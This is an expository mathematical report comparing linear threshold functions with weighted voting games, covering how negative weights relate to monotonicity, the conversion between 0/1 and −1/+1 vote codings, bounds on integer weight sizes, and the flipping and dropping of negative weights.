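# Linear Threshold Functions and Weighted Voting Games: When They Are the Same and What Negative Weights Change

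## Two names for one kind of rule: threshold functions and voting games

A linear threshold function takes several yes/no inputs, each with a numerical weight, and outputs yes exactly when the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to at least a fixed number, the threshold. A weighted voting game is a decision rule in which each voter has a weight, and a proposal passes when the weights of its supporters add up to at least a fixed number, the quota. Shareholder meetings work this way, as does the US Electoral College if each state is treated as a single voter. Electrical engineers and computer scientists developed the theory of threshold functions, while game theorists and political scientists developed the theory of voting games. The two definitions differ only in that threshold functions allow negative weights and voting games do not.

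### Boolean functions and thresholds

A Boolean function takes n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and outputs 1 or 0. There are 2ⁿ possible input vectors, and the function is determined by which of them give the output 1. Two formulas that agree on every vector therefore define the same function.

A Boolean function f is a linear threshold function when there are real numbers w₁, …, wₙ (the weights) and t (the threshold) such that

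f(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t.

The weights and the threshold may have either sign. With two inputs, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 is the logical AND, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 is OR, and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 is "x₁ but not x₂". Exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, has no such formula. It would need w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t, and also t > 0, since (0, 0) must give 0. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so (1, 1) would give 1 instead of 0. According to Alton's *Threshold Logic* (1962), a master's thesis for the US Air Force Institute of Technology, fourteen of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs are threshold functions. The exceptions are exclusive or and its negation.

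Geometrically, the 2ⁿ vectors are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the equation w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = t describes a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space in two. A function is a threshold function when some hyperplane separates the corners with output 1 from the corners with output 0. For two inputs the cube is a square, and exclusive or outputs 1 at two opposite corners, which no straight line can separate from the other two. This is why engineers call threshold functions "linearly separable functions" and learning theorists call them "halfspaces".

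A *representation* of a threshold function is a choice of weights and threshold. Every threshold function has infinitely many, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change the function. The threshold can also vary while the weights stay fixed. Only finitely many sums occur, so there is a gap between the largest sum that must give 0 and the smallest that must give 1, and the threshold can be anywhere inside it. The choice between "at least t" and "more than t" is therefore a convention. The gap also means, as Alton points out, that whole-number weights are enough, because one can replace irrational weights with nearby fractions without pushing any sum across the gap, then multiply the weights and threshold by a common denominator.

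### Coalitions and quotas

Game theorists start with n voters who each vote for or against a proposal to change the status quo, with no abstentions. The voters who vote yes form a *coalition*, and a decision rule labels every possible coalition winning or losing. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016), in *Characterization of threshold functions*, call such a rule a *simple game* if the coalition of all voters wins, the empty coalition loses, and the rule is *monotone*, which means that a winning coalition still wins after more voters join it.

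A *weighted voting game* is a simple game for which there are non-negative weights and a positive quota q such that a coalition wins exactly when its members' weights add up to q or more. It is usually written [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. Non-negative weights guarantee monotonicity, because adding a member to a winning coalition cannot bring its total below the quota.

Take [3; 2, 1, 1], with voters A, B and C. Three voters make eight coalitions:

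| Coalition | Vector (A, B, C) | Total weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | loses |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | loses |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | loses |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | loses |
| A, B | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | wins |
| A, C | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | wins |
| B, C | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | loses |
| A, B, C | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | wins |

In words, a proposal passes when A and at least one of B and C support it. The representation [51; 50, 49, 1] gives the same eight outcomes, because A and C have 51 votes between them while B and C have only 50. So a voter with 49 votes and a voter with one vote can have the same role, which is one reason political scientists measure voting power separately from weight. In the UN Security Council, a larger example, a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and each of the five permanent members has a veto. Freixas and colleagues represent it with a quota of 39,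 weight 7 for each permanent member and weight 1 for each of the other ten. All five permanent members and four others reach exactly 39. If one permanent member votes no, the remaining fourteen members reach only 38.

Authors disagree about whether to allow two degenerate rules, the one that passes everything and the one that passes nothing. Einy and Haimanko (2026), in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, exclude both, as Freixas and colleagues do. De Keijzer, Klos and Zhang (2012), in *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally*, keep them because the family of all games then has a tidier structure. The disagreement affects only these two rules because, as Valentiner and Volić (2025) observe in *The Topology of Simple Games*, if a monotone rule makes the coalition of all voters lose, then every coalition loses, and if it makes the empty coalition win, then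 every coalition wins. For non-negative weights with total W, excluding the two rules means requiring 0 < q ≤ W. The rest of this report excludes them.

### Two ways to write down a vote

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the weighted sum is the total weight of the supporters. Much of the theoretical computer science literature instead uses +1 for yes and −1 for no, which makes the weighted sum the margin, meaning the weight in favour minus the weight against. O'Donnell and Servedio define threshold functions with this coding in *The Chow Parameters Problem*, as do Diakonikolas and Pavlou in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018). It also shortens many formulas about random votes, because a vote cast by a fair coin toss averages zero.

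Converting between the codings takes three lines. Let xᵢ be voter i's vote as 0 or 1, and sᵢ the same vote as −1 or +1. Then xᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2. Substituting this into the condition for passing gives

w₁(1 + s₁)/2 + … + wₙ(1 + sₙ)/2 ≥ q,

and after multiplying by 2 and moving the total weight W = w₁ + … + wₙ to the right-hand side,

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ 2q − W.

A quota of q in the 0/1 coding is therefore a threshold of 2q − W in the −1/+1 coding, and a threshold θ in the −1/+1 coding is a quota of (θ + W)/2. The factor of 2 arises because switching a vote from no to yes changes the sum by wᵢ in the 0/1 coding and by 2wᵢ in the −1/+1 coding.

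For [3; 2, 1, 1] the threshold is 2·3 − 4 = 2. If A and B are in favour and C is against, the margin is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the proposal passes, but if only B and C are in favour, the margin is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 and it fails. Mistakenly keeping 3 as the threshold for margins would give a different rule, unanimity, since the only margin above 2 is 4, which requires three yes votes. When the weights add up to 1, as in Einy and Haimanko's definition, the threshold is 2q − 1, so a quota of one half becomes a threshold of zero and a quota of two thirds becomes a threshold of one third.

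The conversion can change the sign of the quota. Under [1; 1, 1, 1], one supporter out of three is enough, and the corresponding threshold is 2 − 3 = −1. A negative threshold in a computer science paper can therefore correspond to an ordinary voting game with a positive quota. The requirement that the quota be positive becomes θ > −W. The conversion leaves the weights and their signs unchanged, so a question about negative weights has the same answer in both codings.

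Another common notation puts the threshold on the left-hand side as an extra weight w₀. O'Donnell and Servedio take the sign of w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, so that w₀ = W − 2q. Alton describes the extra weight in hardware terms, as an additional input that is permanently on. In a voting game, it would be a block of votes that the chair always casts the same way.

### A dictionary

Each coalition can be written as a vector with a 1 for every member and a 0 for everyone else. With this encoding, nearly every term in one field has a counterpart in the other. Freixas and colleagues list these pairs so that specialists in threshold logic can use results about games, and the table below draws on their list.

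| Threshold logic, learning theory | Voting theory |
|---|---|
| variable, input | voter, player |
| input vector | coalition |
| true vector (output 1) | winning coalition |
| false vector (output 0) | losing coalition |
| irrelevant variable | null voter (whose vote never changes the outcome) |
| variable equal to 1 in every true vector | voter with a veto |
| threshold | quota |
| monotone Boolean function, not constant | simple game |
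| threshold function or halfspace, with non-negative weights | weighted voting game |

The qualification in the last row matters. Freixas and colleagues pair "threshold function" with "weighted game" without it, which does no harm in their paper because they work only with monotone functions, but the pairing is wrong for threshold functions in general. The word "majority" can also mislead. Game theorists often call weighted voting games "weighted majority games", and O'Donnell and Servedio follow them, although the quota need not be near half the total weight. In Alton's thesis, "majority logic" usually has a much narrower meaning, the study of circuits built from gates that output 1 when at least two of three inputs are 1.

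### Two literatures

The engineers came to the subject through hardware. Alton traces their interest to Karnaugh's work on ferrite cores, small magnetic rings with several wires wound around them. Each wire carries an input current, the number of turns in its winding acts as the weight, and the core switches when the combined magnetic force is strong enough. One such gate could replace several AND and OR gates. It also resembled the mathematical models of the neuron of the time, which attracted people who wanted to build pattern-recognition machines. By 1962 the field had a large literature but no textbook, and Alton complains that its terminology was confusing, with the same functions called "realizable", "setting", "linear input" and "linearly separable". Negative weights were routine, and Alton's procedure for finding weights gives a negative weight to every input that helps to switch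 the gate on by being off.

Game theorists started from coalitions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced a narrower version of simple games in their 1944 book on game theory. Shapley's 1954 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Simple Games*, defined simple games as those in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent", and tabulated all those with up to four players. Dedekind had counted the same objects in 1897, in work unrelated to voting. In 1954, Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* applied the theory to the United States Congress. A voter whose support counts against a proposal has no obvious place in this theory. In an earlier version of their paper, Freixas and colleagues remark that non-monotone functions are more natural in threshold logic than in simple games.

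Engineers and game theorists both wanted to know which rules can be represented by weights, and they duplicated a good deal of work. In October 2026, Einy and Haimanko traced the question to Isbell's 1956 and 1958 papers on games and to Elgot (1960) and Muroga (1971) in threshold logic. Freixas and colleagues credit Isbell with anticipating some of the engineers' results. In 1961, C.-K. Chow proved that n + 1 summary numbers are enough to identify a threshold function of n variables among all Boolean functions. O'Donnell and Servedio report that the game theorist Lapidot later rediscovered the theorem independently.

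As far as Freixas and colleagues know, the first paper to link the two fields was Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). They studied a measure of voting power and found formally equivalent theories in fields "ranging from sociology to electrical engineering". They described these theories partly in the hope of saving mathematicians from proving the same things twice. Taylor and Zwicker's book *Simple Games* (2000) treats the link more fully and presents the main results of threshold logic in the vocabulary of game theory.

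Since then, authors have tended to state the relation in a single sentence. De Keijzer and colleagues write that threshold functions "are essentially weighted voting games where negative weights are allowed". Diakonikolas and Pavlou say that weighted voting games are equivalent to threshold functions with non-negative weights. Some game theorists also allow negative weights. For example, Freixas and Kurz begin *On α-roughly weighted games* (2011) with Boolean functions that need not be monotone and weights that may be negative, then narrow the class.

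Allowing negative weights can produce rules that are not voting games, but a formula with a negative weight may also describe an ordinary voting game. Under the rule x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, voter 1 wins alone but loses when voter 2 joins, so the rule is not monotone and therefore not a simple game. Under 3x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2, voter 1 wins alone with a total of 3 and still wins with voter 2, with a total of 2, while every coalition without voter 1 loses. This is the voting game [1; 1, 0], in which voter 1 decides everything, so the negative weight is unnecessary. The phrase "if we allow negative weights" can therefore refer to the rule itself or only to the weights chosen to represent it, and the reader needs to be able to tell which.

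## Why non-negative weights give exactly the monotone threshold functions

The formula 3x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2 has a negative weight and still describes a voting game, while x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 does not. The difference lies in the outcomes the two formulas produce:

*Theorem.* A threshold function is a weighted voting game if and only if it is monotone and not constant.

By the theorem, any non-constant monotone threshold function can be written with non-negative weights, even if it was originally written with some negative ones.

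### From weights to a simple game

A threshold rule with non-negative weights is a simple game if 0 < q ≤ W, where q is the quota and W is the total weight. It meets all three conditions: the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all voters wins, and the rule is monotone because adding members cannot lower a coalition's total.

Writers on Boolean functions often say "positive" where game theorists say "monotone". *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) notes that a threshold function is positive if it can be defined by a single inequality with non-negative weights.

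### From a monotone function to non-negative weights

The other direction depends on a lemma.

*Lemma.* If a monotone threshold function has a representation in which voter i has negative weight, then voter i is a null voter.

To prove it, let S be any coalition that does not contain i. Since i's weight is negative, S has a larger total weight than S plus i. So if S plus i reaches the threshold, S does too, and i's joining can never turn a loss into a win. By monotonicity, it can never turn a win into a loss either. The two coalitions therefore always have the same outcome, so i is null by definition.

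Now we replace i's weight with zero and keep the threshold t. Coalitions without i keep their totals. A coalition with i now has the total it would have if i left, and by the lemma i's leaving doesn't change the outcome. So the new weights give the same function. Repeating this for each negative weight leaves only non-negative ones. The threshold t is a valid quota. It is positive because the empty coalition has total 0 and loses, and it is at most the new total weight because the coalition of all voters wins. This proves the theorem.

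Null voters give a second way to see the lemma. Freixas and colleagues call a voter null if the voter belongs to no minimal winning coalition, meaning a winning coalition that loses if any member leaves. A voter with negative weight is null, because a winning coalition's total would rise if that voter left, and the coalition would still win.

Game theorists have used the lemma mostly in passing. Gvozdeva and Slinko (2009), in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*, use it in one step of a proof and cite Taylor and Zwicker's book for a similar remark. They add that one can replace the negative weight with "a very small positive weight" instead of zero. A null voter can therefore have positive weight. In [5; 3, 3, 1], for example, the third voter is null because 3 + 1 is less than 5 and 3 + 3 already exceeds it.

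*On α-roughly weighted games* sets all the negative weights to zero at once. This cannot decrease a winning coalition's total, so the total still reaches the threshold. A losing coalition's new total equals the old total of its members whose weights were not negative. By monotonicity, those members also form a losing coalition, so this total is below the threshold. The argument also applies to any monotone rule in which winning coalitions have a total of at least 1 and losing ones have a total of at most some number α ≥ 1, so that the two ranges may overlap.

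Monotonicity is essential here. Suppose there are three voters and the only winning coalitions are {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. With weights 1, 1 and −2, no losing coalition has a total above 1, so α = 1 is enough. With non-negative weights, voters 1 and 2 each need a weight of at least 1. The coalition of all three voters then has a total of at least 2 but loses, so α must be at least 2.

### A negative weight that does nothing

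The table gives each coalition's total for the function 3x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ ≥ 5, with the original weights and with the weight −1 replaced by 0.

| Coalition | Total with −1 | Total with 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | loses |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | loses |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | loses |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | loses |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 6 | wins |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | loses |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | loses |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | wins |

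Suppose a proposal passes exactly when voters 1 and 2 both support it, so voter 3 makes no difference. The proof gives the representation [5; 3, 3, 0]. With these weights, the only possible totals are 0, 3 and 6, so any quota above 3 and up to 6 gives the same game. One such representation is [6; 3, 3, 0], and dividing its quota and weights by 3 gives another, [2; 1, 1, 0].

The function is monotone only because voter 3's weight is small enough to fit into a gap between the totals that coalitions of voters 1 and 2 can have. If one of those coalitions had a total of 5.5, it would win without voter 3 and lose with voter 3. The same reasoning limits negative weights in general. If the negative weights in a monotone, non-constant function add up to −η, no coalition of the other voters can have a total of at least t but less than t + η, because it would win on its own and lose once all the voters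 with negative weights joined. When the other voters are added one at a time to an empty coalition, the total starts below t and ends at t + η or more, because the coalition of all voters wins. A single voter must therefore raise the total from below t to at least t + η, so that voter's weight is greater than η.

So in a monotone function the largest weight exceeds the absolute values of all the negative weights put together. *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* (2015), which is about how many values of an unknown function one must look up to test whether it is monotone, proves nearly the same result, that a non-constant threshold function is not monotone if its negative weights add up, in absolute value, to more than its largest weight. A function whose largest weight exceeds that sum may still not be monotone. For instance, 3x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ ≥ 3 has the same weights as the example,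 but it is not monotone, because voter 1 wins alone with a total of 3 and loses when voter 3 joins and lowers the total to 2.

### Constants, quotas and ties

The theorem excludes the two constant functions because the definition of a simple game does. De Keijzer and colleagues include them on both sides, and the correspondence is still exact, since every coalition wins with a quota of 0 and none wins with a quota above the total weight. Mixing the two conventions leads to mistakes. With two voters, there are six monotone threshold functions (x₁, x₂, AND, OR and the two constants) but only four simple games.

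The lemma also holds for constant functions, since its proof never uses the outcomes of the empty and full coalitions. For example, the function −x₁ ≥ −1 always outputs yes. Dropping the negative weight leaves 0 ≥ −1, and raising the quota from −1 to 0 doesn't change the function, because non-negative weights never sum to less than zero.

With weights of both signs, a proposal with no supporters passes if the threshold is zero or less. For example, the rule −x₁ ≥ 0 passes a proposal exactly when voter 1 votes no. With non-negative weights, such a threshold gives the rule that passes everything. This is why the definition of a weighted voting game requires a positive quota.

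Authors also differ on whether a coalition must reach the quota or exceed it, sometimes within one paper. De Keijzer and colleagues write in their introduction that a winning coalition's weight "exceeds the quota", but their formal definition only requires it to reach the quota. In the 2017 paper on extremal points, the function outputs 1 exactly when the sum exceeds t. Using the wrong convention can change the rule. For example, if [3; 2, 1, 1] required more than 3, only the coalition of all three voters would win. "More than t" is equivalent to "at least q" when q is the smallest total above t. For whole-number weights and a whole-number t, q = t + 1 works. The "more than t" convention also allows a threshold of zero, since x₁ + x₂ > 0 is the ordinary OR. The proof of the lemma works under either convention because it only compares one total with another.

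Some papers avoid the question by forbidding ties. *Anti-Hadamard matrices, coin weighing, threshold gates and indecomposable hypergraphs* (Alon and Vũ, 1997), for example, requires that no sum equal the threshold. This excludes no functions, because one can always move the threshold into the gap between the winning and losing totals.

Weights can express some tie-breaking rules but not others. If a committee of four has one vote each and its chair decides when the vote is 2–2, the weighted game [5; 3, 2, 2, 2] gives the same results. But a rule might also settle each tied coalition separately. Gvozdeva and Slinko call such games *roughly weighted*. Coalitions above the quota win, coalitions below it lose, and coalitions exactly at the quota may win or lose. With six voters of weight 1 and a quota of 3, twenty coalitions tie, and some ways of settling them produce monotone rules that no weights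 can express.

*On α-roughly weighted games* points out that allowing a quota of zero would leave the definition of a roughly weighted game with almost no restriction. Any simple game can be extended by giving its voters weight 0 and adding a voter of weight 1 who wins alone. Every coalition of the original voters then has total weight 0, which ties the quota, and the ties can be settled to match the original game.

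### One rule, many weight vectors

The theorem matches functions with games rather than weight vectors with weight vectors, because each threshold function has uncountably many representations. De Keijzer and colleagues describe a one-to-one match between weighted voting games and the threshold functions that have at least one representation with non-negative weights. The function given by 3x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ ≥ 5 qualifies despite its negative weight, because x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 represents the same function.

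Rescaling removes only some of the freedom in choosing weights. Authors often fix the quota or the total weight at 1, but [3; 2, 1, 1] and [51; 50, 49, 1] give the same game and remain different after rescaling because they are not multiples of each other. Choosing the smallest whole numbers doesn't always give a unique representation either, since several can tie for the smallest sum. De Keijzer and colleagues report that Kurz had to classify the games with such ties separately when enumerating the weighted voting games with up to nine players.

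Deciding whether two weight vectors give the same function is co-NP-complete, as Håstad (2025) notes in *Efficiently finding small representations for LTFs*. A single coalition on which the functions disagree shows that they differ, but unless P = NP, no fast method can always decide whether such a coalition exists. To prove hardness, let a₁, …, aₙ be positive whole numbers, code the votes s₁, …, sₙ as −1 and +1, and let M = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ. Since M is a whole number, the functions 2M + 1 ≥ 0 and 2M − 1 ≥ 0 disagree only when M = 0. They are therefore the same exactly when the numbers cannot be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is the NP-complete partition problem.

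The same construction, together with the lemma, shows that it is hard to tell whether a formula with a negative weight defines a voting game. We add a voter with vote s₀ and weight −1 and consider the rule 2M − s₀ ≥ 0. By the lemma, this rule is monotone only if the new voter is null, which happens exactly when the original voters cannot be split into two groups of equal total weight. The weights 3, 2, 1 can be split this way, since 3 = 2 + 1. When voter 1 is in favour and the other two are against, the proposal passes only if the new voter opposes it, so the rule is not monotone. The weights 4, 1, 1 cannot be split equally, so the new voter never matters and the rule is a voting game despite the negative weight.

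### How large whole-number weights must be

Whole-number weights are always enough, but how large they must be is a harder question. Muroga, Toda and Takasu had an upper bound by 1961, and *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) remarks that others rediscovered it several times, while more than thirty years passed before anyone found a matching lower bound. The upper bound says that every threshold function of n variables has whole-number weights no larger in absolute value than

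(n + 1)^((n+1)/2) / 2ⁿ.

This is 2 for three voters, 76 (rounded down) for eight and 131,072 for fifteen.

Håstad's *On the size of weights for threshold gates* gives a proof, using votes coded as −1 and +1. It moves the threshold to the left-hand side, so that the function is the sign of a sum with n + 1 unknowns, which are the n weights and the threshold. It scales the unknowns so that every sum is at least 1 in absolute value and, among all such choices, picks one in which as many sums as possible equal 1 or −1. These equations determine all the unknowns. Otherwise, one could slide the unknowns along a free direction until another sum reached 1 or −1, which contradicts having chosen as many such sums as possible.

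So the unknowns solve a system of n + 1 linear equations in which every coefficient is 1 or −1. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is a ratio of two determinants with the same denominator, and multiplying by that denominator gives whole numbers. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant of this size with entries ±1 is at most (n + 1)^((n+1)/2) in absolute value, and every such determinant is divisible by 2ⁿ. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the bound. If the function is monotone, we can replace any negative weights with zero, which makes no weight larger in absolute value. So every weighted voting game has non-negative whole-number weights within the same bound.

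Some threshold functions need a weight on the order of 2^(n/2), because there are at least 2^(n²/2) threshold functions and smaller weights cannot produce that many. One example that needs weights of essentially this size is the function that determines which of two binary numbers is greater. It can be computed with weights 1, 2, 4, … for the digits of one number and −1, −2, −4, … for the digits of the other.

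Håstad closed most of the remaining gap in 1994 with a rule for n = 2ᵐ voters. Each voter gets a different string of m plus and minus signs. Each subset of the m positions divides the voters into two camps, according to the product of their signs in those positions. This gives n divisions. A division's score is the sum of the votes in the plus camp minus the sum in the minus camp. The divisions are listed by the size of their subsets, with neighbouring subsets differing in at most two positions, and the sign of the last non-zero score decides the outcome. This is a threshold function because no score exceeds n in absolute value, so multiplying the scores by 1, n + 1, (n + 1)², … makes each non-zero score outweigh all the earlier ones together.

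Håstad shows that the coefficient for a subset of size k ≥ 2 must be more than 2^(k−1) − 1 times the one before it. Subsets have m/2 members on average, and multiplying these factors over all n subsets gives roughly 2^((n log₂ n)/2 − n), which matches the upper bound up to a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential in n. By his theorem, every weight in every whole-number representation of this rule for 64 voters is more than 4 × 10¹⁶ in absolute value. The upper bound for 64 voters is just under 2¹³².

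Some of the weights in Håstad's rule are negative, but the result holds for voting games too. Swapping the meaning of a voter's yes and no changes the sign of that voter's weight but not its size.

Håstad's theorem covers only powers of two. For other numbers of voters n, one can apply it to the largest power of two below n and ignore the remaining voters, but when n is almost twice that power, the resulting lower bound is only about the square root of the upper bound. Alon and Vũ closed this gap by combining matrices built on Håstad's construction, one for each power of two in the binary expansion of n. For every n, they obtain functions that need weights of about 2^((n log₂ n)/2 − 2n).

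These results establish what size of weights is sufficient, but they may not show how to find a smaller representation from one with enormous weights. Linear programming can do this when there are few enough voters to list all 2ⁿ outcomes. For larger n, Håstad's 2025 paper gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the given weights and produces weights of about 4n² binary digits each, although order n log n digits would be enough. The algorithm shrinks the weights step by step. If every sum is far from zero, it can safely halve all the weights and round them. If some sums are close to zero, it finds the space spanned by the corresponding votes, keeps the part of the weight vector in that space unchanged and shrinks the rest. Håstad suspects that finding nearly the smallest weights is hard, but has no proof. One obstacle is that even checking a proposed answer requires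 deciding whether two weight vectors give the same function.

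## What a negative weight does, and two ways to remove it

The rule x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 passes a proposal that only voter 1 supports but rejects one that both voters support. It therefore breaks two of the three conditions for a simple game, because it is not monotone and the coalition of all voters loses.

With three voters, a rule can break monotonicity alone. An example is x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1:

| Coalition | Total | Outcome |
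|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | loses |
| 1 | 1 | wins |
| 2 | 1 | wins |
| 3 | −1 | loses |
| 1, 2 | 2 | wins |
| 1, 3 | 0 | loses |
| 2, 3 | 0 | loses |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | wins |

The empty coalition loses and the coalition of all three voters wins, as in any simple game. The trouble is in between.

### When one more supporter defeats a proposal

Voter 1 can pass a proposal alone. If voter 3 also supports it, the total falls from 1 to 0 and the proposal fails. If voter 2 then joins them, it passes again. When all three voters agree, the outcome matches their vote. Otherwise, it is the opposite of voter 3's vote.

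Banakh and Michno (2026), in *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis*, discuss this rule for any number of voters under the name "Almost Negation". (Their subject is which constraint problems computers can solve quickly.) With n voters, the contrary voter has weight −(n − 2), everyone else has weight 1, and the quota is 1. For larger n, extra support can do harm on average as well as in particular cases. Suppose each voter independently votes yes with probability p. The proposal then passes with probability

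pⁿ + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹).

The first term is the probability that everyone votes yes, and the second is the probability that the contrary voter votes no while at least one other voter votes yes. For ten voters, the total probability is 50% when p = 0.5 and about 41% when p = 0.6. Under a monotone rule, this probability never falls as p rises.

Negative weights can also make the usual description of a simple game incomplete. Game theorists describe such a game by listing its minimal winning coalitions, those that contain no smaller winning coalition. Every other winning coalition is a minimal one with extra members. As de Keijzer and colleagues note, this list describes a game fully only if the game is monotone.

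In the three-voter example, the minimal winning coalitions are {1} and {2}. Sixteen rules share this list, because {3} and the empty coalition must lose while each of the other four coalitions may win or lose. Only one of the sixteen, [1; 1, 1, 0], is monotone. Under that rule, voter 1 or voter 2 is enough to win. In a threshold function with this list, {1, 2} must win because voters 1 and 2 each reach a positive quota alone, and {1, 2, 3} must win if {1, 3} or {2, 3} does. Five of the sixteen rules meet both conditions, and all five, including the example, are threshold functions.

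The maximal losing coalitions, those that lose although every larger coalition containing them wins, don't describe the rule correctly either. Here they are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the only monotone rule with these maximal losing coalitions is [2; 1, 1, 0], which requires both voter 1 and voter 2. In a simple game, the minimal winning and maximal losing coalitions always describe the same rule, but here the minimal winning coalitions give a rule in which either voter is enough.

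### Flipping a voter

One way to remove a negative weight is to swap the meanings of yes and no on that voter's ballot. If voter 3's ballot asked "Do you oppose the proposal?", a yes would count for the proposal.

*Flipping lemma.* Suppose a threshold function has a representation with threshold t in which voter i has weight w. Flipping voter i gives a function that has a representation with weight −w for voter i and the same weights for the other voters. The threshold becomes t − w in the 0/1 coding and stays the same in the −1/+1 coding.

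For the 0/1 coding, let w be voter i's weight, x the original vote, and y = 1 − x the flipped vote. Then wx = w(1 − y) = w − wy. Substituting this into the condition for passing and moving the constant w to the right-hand side changes the voter's weight from w to −w and the threshold from t to t − w. If w is negative, the threshold rises by |w|.

For the −1/+1 coding, let s be the original vote and r = −s the flipped vote. Then ws = −wr, which has no constant to move, so the threshold θ stays the same. The two results agree under the conversion θ = 2t − W, where W is the total weight, because flipping raises t by |w| and W by 2|w|, and these changes cancel in 2t − W.

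Applying the lemma to x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ + y₃ ≥ 2, which is majority rule among three voters, [2; 1, 1, 1]. Applying it to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 gives x₁ + y₂ ≥ 2, the unanimity rule for two voters. In general, flipping every voter with a negative weight makes all the weights non-negative, and the result is a weighted voting game unless the original function was constant.

In circuit design, the rise in the quota increases a gate's estimated area, which designers calculate by adding the absolute values of its weights and its threshold. *Advancing LUT-based Threshold Logic Synthesis with Enhanced Area Estimation* (Lin and Chen, 2026) uses the function [3; 2, 1, 1], the earlier game of A, B and C. Flipping A and C turns it into −2x_A + x_B − x_C ≥ 0, and flipping all three turns it into −2x_A − x_B − x_C ≥ −1. The estimated area is 7 for the original, 4 with two flips and 5 with three. An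 existing design program assigned 7 to both flipped versions because it treated functions that differ only by flips as the same. Lin and Chen corrected this error and a related one about negated outputs, which reduced circuit area by about 6% on average. In the −1/+1 coding, all three versions have the threshold 2.

Programs that solve systems of weighted inequalities routinely flip variables. *AutoPBO* (2025) assumes non-negative coefficients "without loss of generality", and *On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2025) does the same for programs that count solutions. The assumption is safe because these programs can store "not x" as easily as x, and replacing one with the other doesn't change the number of solutions. The notation [q; w₁, …, wₙ] can't record which voters are flipped, so voting theorists have to list them separately.

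### The flipped set belongs to the rule

A function is *unate* if, for each input, changing that input from no to yes either never turns the output from yes to no or never turns it from no to yes, regardless of how the other voters vote. Which of the two holds may differ between inputs. Equivalently, flipping some of the voters makes the function monotone.

Every threshold function is unate, because switching a given voter from no to yes always changes the total by the same amount. Exclusive or is not unate, because voter 1's yes passes the proposal when voter 2 votes no and defeats it when voter 2 votes yes. This is another proof that exclusive or is not a threshold function.

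Unateness also shows in logical formulas. The three-voter example passes when at least two of "1 votes yes", "2 votes yes" and "3 votes no" are true, so x₁ and x₂ appear in its formula only in plain form and x₃ only in negated form. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) defines unateness through formulas of this kind, and describes monotone voting systems as the case where no variable needs to be negated. It adds that some unate functions, such as "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", cannot be represented by any weights.

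In *Unate Truth Functions*, McNaughton (1961) used this property to decide which functions are linearly separable. He remarked that some logicians and switching theorists already knew much of the material, although nobody had published it. The most widely used modern method for finding weights, as Lin and Chen describe it, still flips the inputs with a negative direction and checks that the resulting function is monotone before it looks for weights.

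The function fixes the sign of every non-null voter's weight, so all its representations call for flipping the same non-null voters. If voter i is not null, some coalition S without i has a different outcome when i joins. Suppose S wins and S plus i loses. Then in every representation S reaches the threshold and S plus i falls short of it, so i's weight is negative. By the same argument, i's weight is positive in every representation if joining turns a loss into a win.

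Null voters are the exception, since they have both directions. The earlier example 3x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ ≥ 5 is the same rule as [5; 3, 3, 1], where the null voter has weight 1 instead of −1. The earlier lemma that a negative weight in a monotone threshold function always belongs to a null voter is a special case, because only null voters can have the negative direction in a monotone function.

Unlike flipping, changing the sign of a weight without moving the quota gives a result that depends on the representation. Both 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ ≥ 3 and 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ ≥ 2 describe the three-voter example. Changing −2 to 2 in the first gives [3; 3, 3, 2], in which voter 3 is null. In the second it gives [2; 3, 3, 2], in which any one voter can pass a proposal. Neither game is majority rule. De Keijzer and colleagues negate 0/1 weights this way when estimating how many weighted voting games there are.

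### Dropping a voter

The other way to remove a negative weight is to replace it with zero and keep the quota. This doesn't change a monotone function, as shown in the proof that monotone threshold functions need no negative weights. For other functions, it gives a different rule.

Suppose a coalition may leave out some of its members when it votes, so that it wins if any subset of it wins under the original rule. It does best by leaving out the members with negative weights, which makes its total the sum of its members' positive weights. It therefore wins when that sum reaches the original quota, just as it would if the negative weights were dropped.

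This description uses only which coalitions win, so the dropped rule doesn't depend on the representation. It is also the smallest monotone rule that passes everything the original rule passes. The three-voter example becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, or [1; 1, 1, 0], the same rule we got from the minimal winning coalitions.

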